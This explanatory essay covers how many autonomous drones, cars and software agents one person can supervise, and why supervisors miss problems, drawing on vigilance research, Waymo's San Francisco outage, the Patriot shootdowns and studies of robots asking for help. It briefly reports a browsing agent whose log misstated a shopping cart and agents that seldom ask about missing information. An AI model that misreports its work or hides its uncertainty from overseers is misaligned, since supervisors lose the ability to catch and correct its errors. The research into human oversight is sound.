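According to Cummings and Mitchell, one person could control 1 to 12 aircraft or 1 to 8 ground vehicles in simulations run by 2008, depending on how autonomous the vehicles were. These figures are old, but later work helps explain why they varied so widely.

Porat and colleagues first asked five experienced military drone operators only to monitor the condition of simulated aircraft. At the start, the operators compared 13 readings for each drone with a paper checklist and could see only one drone's readings at a time. With five drones, they took 5 minutes to check each one and an average of 13 minutes to find the source of a fault. They found the work exhausting within an hour and couldn't imagine supervising a sixth drone.

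The researchers then put all the drones' readings on the screen together and marked each as normal, a warning or a fault. The time to check a drone fell to 2 minutes, and operators detected most faults within about 5 seconds. The results were similar with ten drones. After further changes, which included grouping the readings into four categories, an operator could supervise up to 15, even though the aircraft were no more autonomous than before. The same five people took part in every round, so practice may explain some of the improvement, although the rounds were at least a month apart.

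Operators could supervise only three drones each when they also had to manage missions and cameras. Porat and colleagues then studied how to divide missions among several operators instead of looking for one maximum. Teams generally did better than a single person with the same number of drones, except when the tasks were similar or the search areas overlapped, because coordinating then took more effort than it saved.

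The largest number comes from a US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) programme. Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes four years of trials with swarms of up to 250 drones and ground rovers at military training sites built to resemble towns. A single "swarm commander" used a virtual reality display to choose "plays" (prepared group tactics) and could adjust them slightly. The vehicles then found their own way and carried out the tasks.

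The commanders reported their workload, stress and fatigue every 10 minutes. In the final exercise, which used more than 100 vehicles, an algorithm also used data from body-worn sensors to estimate the commander's overall workload and the load on each sense. The estimate often crossed the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commander completed the missions. In one mission segment, the algorithm classed 95% of its estimates as normal, and the longest overload lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds.

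This is good evidence that a trained person can direct 100 vehicles through group commands. It doesn't show a fan-out of 100 in Olsen and Goodrich's sense, because the commander wasn't bringing each vehicle back to standard in turn. If 100 vehicles are carrying out five plays, the commander has roughly five things to supervise. A swarm can also finish its mission after losing a vehicle or two to an obstacle, while a taxi company can't accept losing a car with a passenger in it. Measuring the commander's workload also doesn't show how many vehicles were in trouble without the commander knowing. If a vehicle had needed urgent help during the longest overload, it might have waited more than three minutes.

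### Which system gets attention first

The order in which a supervisor helps several systems can matter as much as how many there are. In a hypothetical example, three drones each need 2 minutes of help. The first will run out of battery in 3 minutes, the second will lose sight of a possible victim in 5, and the third has finished its area and is hovering safely. A supervisor who helps them in that order finishes each in time. One who starts with the third drone gets to the first when it has 1 minute of battery left, which isn't enough.

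Crandall and colleagues tried to calculate the best order in which to help the robots in the maze. Their model has four parts: how a robot's state changes while a person helps it, how it changes when left alone, how long the person takes to choose the next robot, and which robot they choose. They estimated all four from the 16 people's behaviour. They could then replace the people's choices with a different rule, run the simulation again and see whether the score improved. The rules they compared ranked a robot's possible states for each minute of the mission, so the same problem could have high priority early on and low priority near the end.

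This method assumes that changing the order doesn't affect the other three parts of the model, but it may well do so. A person who chooses a robot already knows why, while someone sent to a robot by the software must spend extra time working out what it needs. After testing the idea with a second group of users, Crandall and colleagues concluded that such a model should guide the supervisor's attention rather than dictate it, because small changes in the situation could make its predictions wrong and people needed room to use their own judgement.

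In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied the same problem for a fleet of robots that learns from a smaller group of people. Each robot gets a priority score, and the available people go to the robots with the highest scores. Nobody is sent to a robot with a score of zero. One version of the score combines whether the robot has broken a constraint, how uncertain it is about what to do and how likely it is to fail. In simulations with 100 robots, the fleet achieved up to 8.8 times as much per unit of human effort as it did under other methods.

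The result suggests that better ranking can sometimes help more than adding staff. But the ranking relies heavily on the robots' own estimates of uncertainty and risk. A robot that is making a mistake but estimates low uncertainty and risk may be placed at the bottom of the list, so a supervisor who follows the list closely may help it last.

### Sharing 70 agents among 3,000 cars

Waymo's cars share a pool of remote assistance agents, just as several drones share one supervisor, but on a much larger scale. The following calculation uses the February 2026 figures of about 70 agents and 3,000 cars, and assumes that each request takes an agent 30 seconds.

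If the agents are busy 70% of the time, 49 of them are working at any moment, and together they answer 98 requests a minute. Each car can then request help about once every 30 minutes, or more often if some of the fleet is parked.

Sharing the requests among all 70 agents keeps the waits very short. If requests arrive independently and at random, only about three in a thousand have to wait, because an agent is nearly always free. If each agent instead handled a fixed group of 43 cars, and the number of requests stayed the same, the average wait would be about a minute. The agents would be just as busy either way, and presumably just as tired.

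Sharing agents works because the cars usually need help at different times. It helps much less when they all need help for the same reason. The 70 agents can answer at most 140 requests a minute, so if 300 cars ask at once, clearing the requests takes over two minutes even if every agent is free. If the normal 98 requests a minute also continue, the agents can clear only 42 of the extra requests each minute, and the backlog lasts about seven minutes. A longer disturbance is worse because requests can keep arriving faster than the agents can answer them. If each car began to ask every 20 minutes instead of every 30, the queue would start to grow by about ten cars a minute.

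### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the cars sometimes sent a remote agent a request for confirmation before crossing.

Waymo later said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day, but that the power cut had caused a spike in requests for confirmation. The requests formed a backlog, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. The company suspended its service in the city.

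Requesting confirmation was a reasonable precaution for a single car, but it was harmful across hundreds of cars because the same event made them all less certain, and they all sent requests. Staffing for an ordinary Saturday would not have covered this. Neither would a fixed ratio of cars to agents, since the number of requests rose when the lights went out but the ratio stayed the same.

In response, Waymo said it would reduce the number of confirmation requests by giving its cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and by revising confirmation rules written when the fleet was smaller. This should shorten the queue and cost much less than keeping hundreds of extra agents for a rare event. But the cars would make some decisions without a human check, so a mistake in how the software handles dark junctions could recur at many of them.

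A supervisor who knows about the power cut could also tell every car in the affected area to treat unlit traffic lights as stop signs, much as the swarm commander chose one play for a group of vehicles. One decision would replace hundreds of requests, though the cars would still need individual help with situations such as a police officer directing traffic by hand.

### Six hours of agents' work for each employee's hour

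People who use software agents face a similar problem, because one person can start many of them in a few minutes. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents that Anthropic's employees directed in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. The ratio was 19 to 1 in the research organisation, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. The six-to-one figure excludes agents that run entirely by themselves (华尔街见闻's Chinese account, *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*).

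The six-to-one figure is a ratio of total hours, not a measure of fan-out, and some of the agents may have been working while their users were asleep. It also includes no standard for the agents' work, and without one nobody can tell whether six agents were too many.

Judging by the study's other figures, human attention seems to be the main limit. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in the Fortune article *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in interactive sessions waiting for a person. The share of sessions that employees spent on "meta-work", the study's term for managing agents, rose from 10% to 22%.

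Reading everything the agents wrote would take even non-technical employees about half their working week. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the study's weekly figures by department, which assume a reading speed of 250 words a minute:

| Department | Hours to read one week of agents' output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
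| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

An engineer who spent 40 hours only reading could get through less than a tenth of the output. Nobody needs to read all of it, since tests can check some of the code and much of the rest may be unimportant. But reading takes so long that fan-out depends strongly on what the person is supposed to do. Suppose an agent works for 20 minutes and then asks a question that takes 2 minutes to answer. If the user only answers questions, fan-out is 20/2 + 1 = 11. If the user also spends 18 minutes reading what the agent has done, it is 20/20 + 1 = 2. A company that relies on its staff to review agents' work needs to use the second number.

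The agents also made it hard to decide which one to deal with first. One engineer compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger. Hochstein, who writes about software failures, connects this with older research on automation, which held that a machine can work well with a person only if it has some understanding of what that person is doing. An agent can't judge when to interrupt if it can't tell whether its user is busy with something important. Some employees had started using one agent to sort the others' requests. This may save them a lot of attention, but they then depend on that agent to recognise the serious requests.

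The 80% figure is easy to overinterpret because an agent may be waiting while its user is busy with five others or while the user is at lunch, and only the first is a sign that the person has too many agents. Hochstein notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle coding agent does little harm, whereas a driverless taxi waiting for an answer may be blocking an ambulance. An employee who only needs to finish a project on time might reasonably leave most agents waiting.

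The study's evidence on quality is limited. According to the Korean summary, the researchers compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't. The adopters added much more code after they started using agents, and people later deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than human code. That is mildly reassuring, but people reverse code only after someone finds a mistake, which is less likely if nobody reads the code. The researchers acknowledge that engineers didn't adopt the agents at random times, so those who started early may have differed in other ways.

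Anthropic also sells the agents and studied its own staff, who have more experience with them than almost anyone and feel pressure to use them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned the report's motives and framing shortly before a possible stock market listing. Anthropic's commercial interest is more reason to doubt the productivity claims than the finding that agents outpace their supervisors, which does little to promote the product. Still, measurements from one AI company are a poor basis for deciding how many agents an accountant or a hospital administrator could supervise.

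## Whether the supervisor notices an emergency in time

The estimate that one person could supervise four drones assumed that the supervisor notices every problem immediately. People often don't, even when they are well trained and have every reason to pay attention. During the Second World War, British radar observers on long flights over the Bay of Biscay missed more of the blips that marked German submarines the longer they watched.

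### How attention fades during a watch

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to find the best shift length for these observers, according to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. In his Clock Test, people watched a six-inch pointer move in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, reports that their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. Many later experiments found the same decline, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. It is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15.

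A 10% fall is fairly modest. If a fresh supervisor would catch 80 faults in 100, a tired one would catch about 72, so the length of the watch doesn't cause most of the misses. But supervisors probably do worse in practice than in the laboratory, because people detect signals less accurately when signals are rare. Some of the classic experiments had about 30 signals an hour, whereas a drone supervisor may go months without an emergency.

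Researchers still disagree about why people miss more signals the longer they watch. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of experiments, considers whether observers become worse at telling a signal from the background, start to want more evidence before they report one, or stop attending to the display. Designers need to know the cause because a clearer picture might help someone who can't make out the signal but won't help someone who is looking away.

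Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a 1958 experiment that the review describes, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced both missed signals and slow responses. An organisation that wants alert supervisors should therefore schedule breaks rather than rely on reminders to concentrate.

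### Why people miss the failures of steady automation

Unlike Mackworth's observers, who had to find the signals themselves, a drone supervisor usually relies on software to find faults and does other work in the meantime. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested this arrangement with 40 people, who each completed four 30-minute sessions on a simple flight simulator. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated system looked for malfunctions and missed some of them. For some people, the system caught the same share of malfunctions throughout, while for others the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

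After about 20 minutes, people using automation whose reliability stayed constant were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed. When watching for malfunctions was their only task, however, people caught them very efficiently regardless of how reliable the automation was. Those who missed malfunctions were able to see them but had turned their attention to other tasks. This is a problem for anyone who supervises several systems, because they always have other tasks.

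The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome it.

After noticing a failure, a supervisor still has to decide what to do. In Endsley and Kiris's (1995) *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, people did a navigation task using an expert system, a program that applies specialist rules to a decision. When the program failed, those with poor situation awareness took longer to make decisions on their own. How much awareness they lost depended on how much control they had kept, and Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working on the problem to passively receiving answers. Giving supervisors more of the decisions could therefore help them recover faster, but it would also increase interaction time and reduce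 the number of systems they could supervise.

### How one system hides trouble in another

A supervisor with ten drones can look closely at only one at a time. If they look at each for 3 seconds, a full round takes 30. A fault that stays on the display will wait about 12 seconds on average before they look at it, and at most 27. If the sign of trouble lasts only 5 seconds, they have a 27% chance of seeing any of it. With three drones, a round takes 9 seconds and the chance rises to 89%. These figures assume that the supervisor never stops to help one drone, which would leave the others unwatched for minutes.

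Experiments give mixed results on whether people get worse at monitoring several displays over time. In one described in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people watched three displays at once, and their detection declined from the first signal. In others, people with 6 to 36 sources to watch showed little or no decline over several hours, although their performance was far from perfect throughout. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, had 52 people watch 16 targets on a simulated air traffic control screen for two hours, and they became significantly slower to detect changes.

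Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, gave 96 people three automated displays that were right 70%, 85% and 95% of the time. Eye tracking showed that people divided their attention roughly equally among the displays, and they were about as good at catching failures on one as on another. It would have been sensible to watch the 70% display most, since it made 60% of all the errors if each display handled the same number of events. People seem to have formed a single level of trust in all three. A supervisor may therefore give a drone with a poor record no more attention than the rest unless the software flags it.

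### Noticing an AI agent's mistakes

People who supervise software agents usually have more time, so studies of them show whether people notice problems when they aren't rushed. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each worked on six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check in two, and passed the check in the other two but had a hidden defect, such as a failure in an unusual case. The researchers had explained in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

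Participants failed to resolve 43 of the 71 hidden defects with a recorded outcome. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They evidently treated a passed check as good enough, much like the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though part of the difference must be the time it takes to fix a defect.

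A visible failure made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defective task came straight after a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure is uncertain because it comes from only six people, but it suggests that a single success can make people relax again. The effect of feedback may last longer. Participants saw their results halfway through, and their success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, although practice could also explain some of that increase.

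Programming skill helped too. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the hidden defects, while beginners resolved 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, which is a reason to doubt that Claude Code's most experienced users catch more errors just because they have used the tool longer.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 employees of a technology company run three tasks at once with a web-browsing agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none got the right answer. In another task, the agent's log listed three items in a shopping cart that contained two, and the participant believed the log. The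 study didn't compare people who had three tasks with people who had one, so it can't show how much multitasking contributed to these errors.

### Why false alarms slow the response to real ones

An alert can reach a supervisor who is looking at something else, but it helps only if the supervisor acts on it. National Academies slides on trust in automation describe the "cry wolf" effect, in which people who have come to distrust an alarm ignore it or turn it off.

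Responding slowly to an alarm that is usually false can be reasonable. Suppose a supervisor gets 20 alerts an hour, each takes a minute to check, and one in 50 is real. Responding to each one immediately would interrupt their other work 20 times an hour to catch one real problem every two and a half hours. Finishing the current job first seems more sensible, and it does no harm when the alert is false, but a real emergency then waits two minutes while the supervisor finishes helping another drone.

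Vigilance research suggests that people, without planning to, report a signal more readily when it is common and less readily when it is rare. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1969 experiment in which people looked for a slightly larger disc in a row of six. The experimenters varied how often a larger disc appeared, from 2% of rows to 36%. People reported a larger disc more readily when larger discs were more common, whether or not one was there. If supervisors do the same with alerts, a long run of false ones will make them demand more evidence before they believe the next.

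Making the detector less sensitive reduces false alarms but also causes it to miss more real faults, which people are bad at catching. Participants in Foroughi's study overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. A false alarm at least shows the supervisor where to look. Reducing false alarms without missing more faults requires better information or a second check.

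### Which displays and alerts help

The best-established improvements are simple. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people detect more signals when the signals are stronger, last longer (up to about four seconds) and combine sound and picture. On long watches, people also detect sounds better than visual signals, partly because they can look away from a screen. When experimenters made it impossible to look away, people detected visual signals as well as sounds. An alert that sounds and stays on the screen is therefore much better than an icon that flashes once.

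The evidence on touch is less clear. The same chapter ranks it below hearing for long watches, but *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which touch directed people's attention better than sounds or images did. Both could be right, because noticing a faint vibration during a two-hour watch is a different task from reacting to a strong one that points towards a hazard.

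In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), Wang, Xing and colleagues tried the second use with a vest that vibrates on the side the danger is coming from. Eighteen people used screens, the vest or both to monitor a simulated driverless car or drone while up to three other vehicles closed in on it. They rated their situation awareness higher with the vest, with or without the screens, than with the screens alone, and reported no extra workload. They rated their awareness lower for the drone than for the car, since the drone's hazards could come from 14 positions at three heights and the car's from eight on the ground.

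However, these are ratings, and Wang and colleagues note that the questionnaire they used tracks people's confidence more closely than their knowledge. The coding study shows that the two can differ widely. The vest looks promising, but the experiment doesn't establish that people who wore it detected more hazards.

A redesigned display can increase misplaced confidence. After their first study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display for the browser agent that listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. In a test with 12 people, participants found errors faster than with the old display but judged the answers no more accurately overall. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Porat's redesigned drone display is still one of the clearest successes, because operators found faults much faster with it.

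### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. A British defence minister told Parliament that the battery had mistaken the aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar (Caplin, 2004).

The crew did notice the apparent threat. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, their screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. The Patriot classified objects by features such as speed, altitude and angle of descent, and its criteria were very broad because they had to cover missiles from all over the world. The crew also queried the aircraft's identification system, which should have answered automatically but had failed. The UK Ministry of Defence found that the object met all the criteria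 for a missile and that the crew had followed their rules for self-defence.

The Patriot crew had little other information. FlightGlobal reported that the operators were newly trained and that the battery was working on its own because vital communications equipment was still on its way to the Gulf. According to The Cove, three minutes passed between the classification and the destruction of the aircraft. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reports that the Patriot crew had 60 seconds to decide, which excludes other parts of the sequence, such as the interceptor's flight. More time would have helped only if someone could have given the crew information from outside the Patriot, such as a list of aircraft due back.

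Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how the precautions after this accident contributed to the next one. Commanders wanted a second look before any shot, so they had the batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer who directed the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare to fire. Because the system was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. While searching for the nonexistent missile, the interceptor found a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

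The standby setting kept the system from firing without approval, and the officer turned it off without realising that this would approve a shot. An Army board recommended a reprimand because it believed there was enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thinks the board was judging in hindsight. The crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and he doubts they were certain that they had hit an aircraft.

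Fox News reported that Patriots also appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles, and that a US fighter bombed a Patriot radar after the system wrongly tracked the plane. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war. According to SpaceNews, the board's summary of its report shows that it blamed too much autonomy, poor identification systems and a failure to combine the Patriot's data with that of other sensors. The board wanted operators to play a greater role in choosing targets.

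The US Air Force immediately took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and still held that authority in 2017. Later, the Army added further checks before a shot, accepted that the system can be wrong and taught crews how to question its classifications. But Hawley reports that the Army hadn't substantially lengthened training, and that similar mistakes still happened in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. He is well informed but hardly neutral, because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992 and helped to investigate the accidents.

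A general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", which is a vigilance problem. But neither accident happened because a crew failed to see an alert, so a louder alarm wouldn't have prevented them. In the first, the crew had no independent way to check a wrong classification, and in the second, an officer misunderstood or forgot what the system would do next.

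### A fast emergency and a slow one

An intervention works only if its steps take less time in total than the emergency does. The table compares these times for two problems with a search drone. In the first, another aircraft is 50 metres away and flying straight at the drone at 15 metres a second, so it will hit the drone in 3.3 seconds. The distance and speed come from Wang's simulation. In the second, the drone's battery is draining too quickly and will be empty in 10 minutes. The times for the steps are illustrative.

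| Step | Collision course | Draining battery |
|---|---|---|
| The sign appears | 0.3 seconds | 30 seconds |
| The supervisor notices | 1 second | 120 seconds |
| The supervisor understands | 1.5 seconds | 90 seconds |
| The supervisor decides | 0.5 seconds | 20 seconds |
| The command arrives | 0.2 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| The command takes effect | 1 second | 150 seconds (the flight home) |
| Total | 4.5 seconds | 410 seconds |
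| Time to harm | 3.3 seconds | 600 seconds |

The supervisor reacts too late to prevent the collision, even though they were already looking at the right drone. A vibrating vest that cut the time to notice to 0.2 seconds would reduce the total to 3.7 seconds, which is still too long. A supervisor partway through checking ten drones in turn would take about 12 seconds longer on average to get to this one. Only the drone itself can avoid the crash, and it must start moving within 2.3 seconds because getting out of the way takes another second.

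A low battery leaves the supervisor much more time. The table allows two minutes to finish helping another drone and 90 seconds to understand the problem. Part of that time goes to switching tasks. Saghafian and colleagues report that people in automated vehicles often need about 27 seconds to recover from another task before they take over. The supervisor still has 190 seconds to spare. But if the supervisor has learned from several false battery alerts to leave such warnings for four minutes, the total rises to 650 seconds and the drone runs out of power on the way back.

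The drone's safe fallback is to fly home, which takes 150 seconds. It must therefore turn back by itself no later than 450 seconds after the trouble starts, or earlier if the designer wants a reserve. It does this even if the supervisor never sees the alert. Until it turns back, the supervisor can look for a better option, such as a closer place to land or another drone to take over the search.

### Pulling over and flying home

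A driverless car's usual fallback is to pull over. It slows down, looks for a gap in the next lane, moves across, stops on the shoulder and turns on its hazard lights. To do this, it needs working brakes and steering, and a view of the traffic beside it. If the sensors that provide that view are faulty, the car may only be able to stop where it is, so it needs backups for the equipment its fallback depends on.

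Stopping in a traffic lane can cause a crash. Suppose a car has stopped just past a bend, and a driver coming up behind at 30 metres a second (67 mph) sees it from 100 metres away. The driver covers 45 metres in the 1.5 seconds it takes to react, and needs another 64 metres to stop under hard braking. The total is 109 metres, so the driver hits the stopped car at about 25 mph. Continuing slowly to the next exit might be safer if the car's sensors and steering still work.

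A drone's usual fallback is return-to-launch, in which it typically climbs to a preset height, flies straight back to where it took off and lands. This works well when the drone loses its radio link, because it doesn't need instructions. It doesn't work when the drone has lost its satellite fix and has no other way to tell where it is, like the one heading for the bridge in the earlier example. That drone has to hover using its other sensors or land immediately, and if it is over a river, landing probably means losing it.

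Flying home can also be dangerous. The preset height has to clear every bridge, tree and power line on the way, and drones that lose contact at the same time need different heights so that they don't collide as they return to the same place. A headwind may drain the battery before the drone gets home. A drone that flies at 10 metres a second needs 200 seconds to cover 2 kilometres in still air, but 400 seconds against a wind of 5 metres a second. If it turns back into that wind with five minutes of battery left, it will come down 500 metres short.

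Other people may also need the machine to keep moving, as they did when Waymo cars stood still in Austin and San Francisco. For a missile battery, stopping means not firing. That protects friendly aircraft, but Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get permission from the Air Force, so requiring permission in effect took the Patriot out of the fight. No more ballistic missiles came, which he attributes to luck.

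Stopping a software agent partway through a task can also cause problems, though on a smaller scale. If a user stops an agent halfway through moving customer records to a new database, some records may exist in both places and others in neither. A safer stop command would let the agent finish the current batch or undo it, but the designer has to build that in beforehand.

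## Whether a system knows when it needs help

A driverless car requests help with a row of cones, or pulls over by itself, only after its software detects that something may be wrong. If supervisors wait for requests, safety therefore depends on how well each system detects its own problems.

### Doubt and confident error

Suppose a search drone's vision model rates a shape under the riverbank as 55% likely to be a person and 45% likely to be a log. The software can detect that uncertainty and alert the supervisor. Another drone passes a victim in a brown coat, and its model rates the shape as 97% likely to be a log. That drone flies on without alerting the supervisor, because the model's output is the same as it would be for a real log.

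More accurate confidence wouldn't remove high-confidence errors. A model is well calibrated if it is right as often as its confidence suggests, for example in 97 of every 100 cases where it is 97% confident. If such a model labels 1,000 shapes as logs with 97% confidence, about 30 of them are something else. A system that asks for help only when confidence is below 90% would send none of those 30 to a person. Raising the threshold to 98% would send all of them, along with about 970 actual logs.

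A supervisor who only responds to requests for help can't tell a drone with no problem from a drone with a problem it hasn't detected, because neither sends a request.

### How a robot can decide when to ask

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, gave robots a systematic way to decide when to ask. In one of their examples, someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but the counter has both a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on it. A language model lists four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then treats the list as a multiple-choice question, and the probability it gives each option serves as its confidence in that option.

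These confidences may be much too high or too low. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that allows for this by checking them against cases where people know the right answer. It has five steps:

1. Collect calibration cases, which are situations like those the robot will face, and have a person mark the correct plan in each.
2. Score each case as 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct plan. A high score means that the model gave the correct plan little confidence.
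3. Choose an acceptable error rate and use it to set a threshold. With *n* cases and an error rate of *e*, put the scores in order from the smallest and take the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *e*), rounded up.
4. In a new situation, keep every plan in which the model's confidence is at least 1 minus the threshold.
5. Act if exactly one plan remains, and otherwise ask a person.

With 99 cases and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.75, the robot keeps plans with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. If three plans have confidences of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, the robot keeps the first two and asks which bowl the person meant. If the confidences are 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, it keeps only the first plan and carries it out.

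The method works because the new situation is just like the calibration cases, so its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the 99 old ones. The score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the correct plan passes the threshold.

This argument holds even if the model's confidences are inaccurate. A worse model gets higher scores in calibration, which lowers the confidence a plan needs to remain an option, so there are more plans to ask about. Ren and colleagues also tried the method with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that favoured some answer letters. The method still reached its target, but the system asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% with the Google model they mainly used.

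A stricter error rate also leads to more questions. At 5%, the threshold in the example is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 0.92, a plan needs a confidence of only 0.08 to pass, and the robot that was 85% confident now has to ask as well.

A robot that is right 90% of the time at each of ten independent steps completes only about 35% of its tasks. For multi-step tasks, Ren and colleagues therefore score each calibration example by the robot's lowest confidence in the correct action at any step, so that the chosen error rate applies to the whole task.

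### What the guarantee covers

The robot is guaranteed to complete at least the chosen share of new tasks, with a person's help when it asks. This guarantee assumes that the model has an accurate description of the objects in front of the robot, that the robot can carry out the plan, and that the person answers correctly. In the kitchen tests, the robot had a correct plan 87% of the time but completed the task only 76% of the time, presumably because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan.

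The guarantee also covers all tasks together, including the ones where a person helped, so the actions the robot takes without asking can be wrong much more often. In the kitchen, it asked for help in 67 of every 100 cases and had a wrong plan in 13. If all 13 were among the 33 cases where it didn't ask, 39% of its unaided plans were wrong. The true share may be far lower, because some of the 13 could be cases where the robot asked but left the correct plan off its list. But a supervisor most needs to know the error rate among unaided actions, and the guarantee doesn't limit that to the rate the designer chose.

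When conditions change, the calibration cases no longer resemble the new ones and the guarantee fails. Suppose a team calibrates its drones on clear days, so that the correct plan falls below the threshold in 10% of cases. In fog, the drones keep using the same threshold, but the correct plan falls below it in 30% of cases, which triples the error rate. The drones may even ask for help less often if fog causes the model to label every shape a log with high confidence.

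The team could recalibrate with foggy cases. Labelling takes little time; Ren and colleagues needed 1.5 to 4 hours to label 400 examples. But somebody has to recognise that conditions have changed and collect enough examples, which is feasible for fog but much harder for an event as rare as the shooting in Austin.

### What the robots did in 2023

Ren and colleagues first tested their method in a simulation with vague instructions, such as to move "a few blocks". The target was 85% success, and their method came closer to it overall than the alternatives did. They then tried it on real robots, one sorting toy food with only partial information about a person's tastes and another working in an office kitchen. They compared it with a method that used the same confidences without calibrating them and was tuned to produce equally good plans.

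| Test | How the robot decided | Correct plan | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy food | Conformal prediction | 76% | 58% of steps |
| Toy food | Uncalibrated confidence | 76% | 72% of steps |
| Toy food | Never asked | 41% | 0% |
| Kitchen | Conformal prediction | 87% | 67% of cases |
| Kitchen | Uncalibrated confidence | 87% | 81% of cases |
| Kitchen | Never asked | 62% | 0% |

Asking for help made a large difference, and calibration reduced the number of questions. But even the calibrated robot asked at least one question in 92% of the toy-food trials, which is close to having a person in the loop. The researchers made the tasks ambiguous on purpose, and their language model, PaLM 2, is now several generations old. A current model would probably reach the same error rate with fewer questions. These figures are therefore a poor guide to how often a robot would ask today, although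 the statistical argument and its assumptions haven't changed.

### Whether software agents ask

Software agents usually have no calibrated threshold for requesting help, so the language model decides when to ask. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks more often on complex tasks, which is encouraging, but the company's records don't show how often Claude should have asked and didn't. Researchers can estimate this better by deliberately removing needed information from a task.

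*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested whether models ask for help during simulated office work. Three models each ran 100 sessions on tasks with missing information, and they could ask a user questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through its actions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through.

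An agent that doesn't ask for help hasn't necessarily failed, since it may find the missing fact in a file or guess correctly. But the tasks can't account for rates of asking that range from 0% to 52%, so much of the difference must come from how the developers trained the models. A company that switches models could therefore halve the number of requests its supervisors receive, even though its agents need help just as often.

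When an agent asks for help also matters. If it takes 60 actions and first asks after 30, an answer that overturns its starting assumption may waste half the work. But a rule to ask everything at the start would miss gaps that become visible only during the work.

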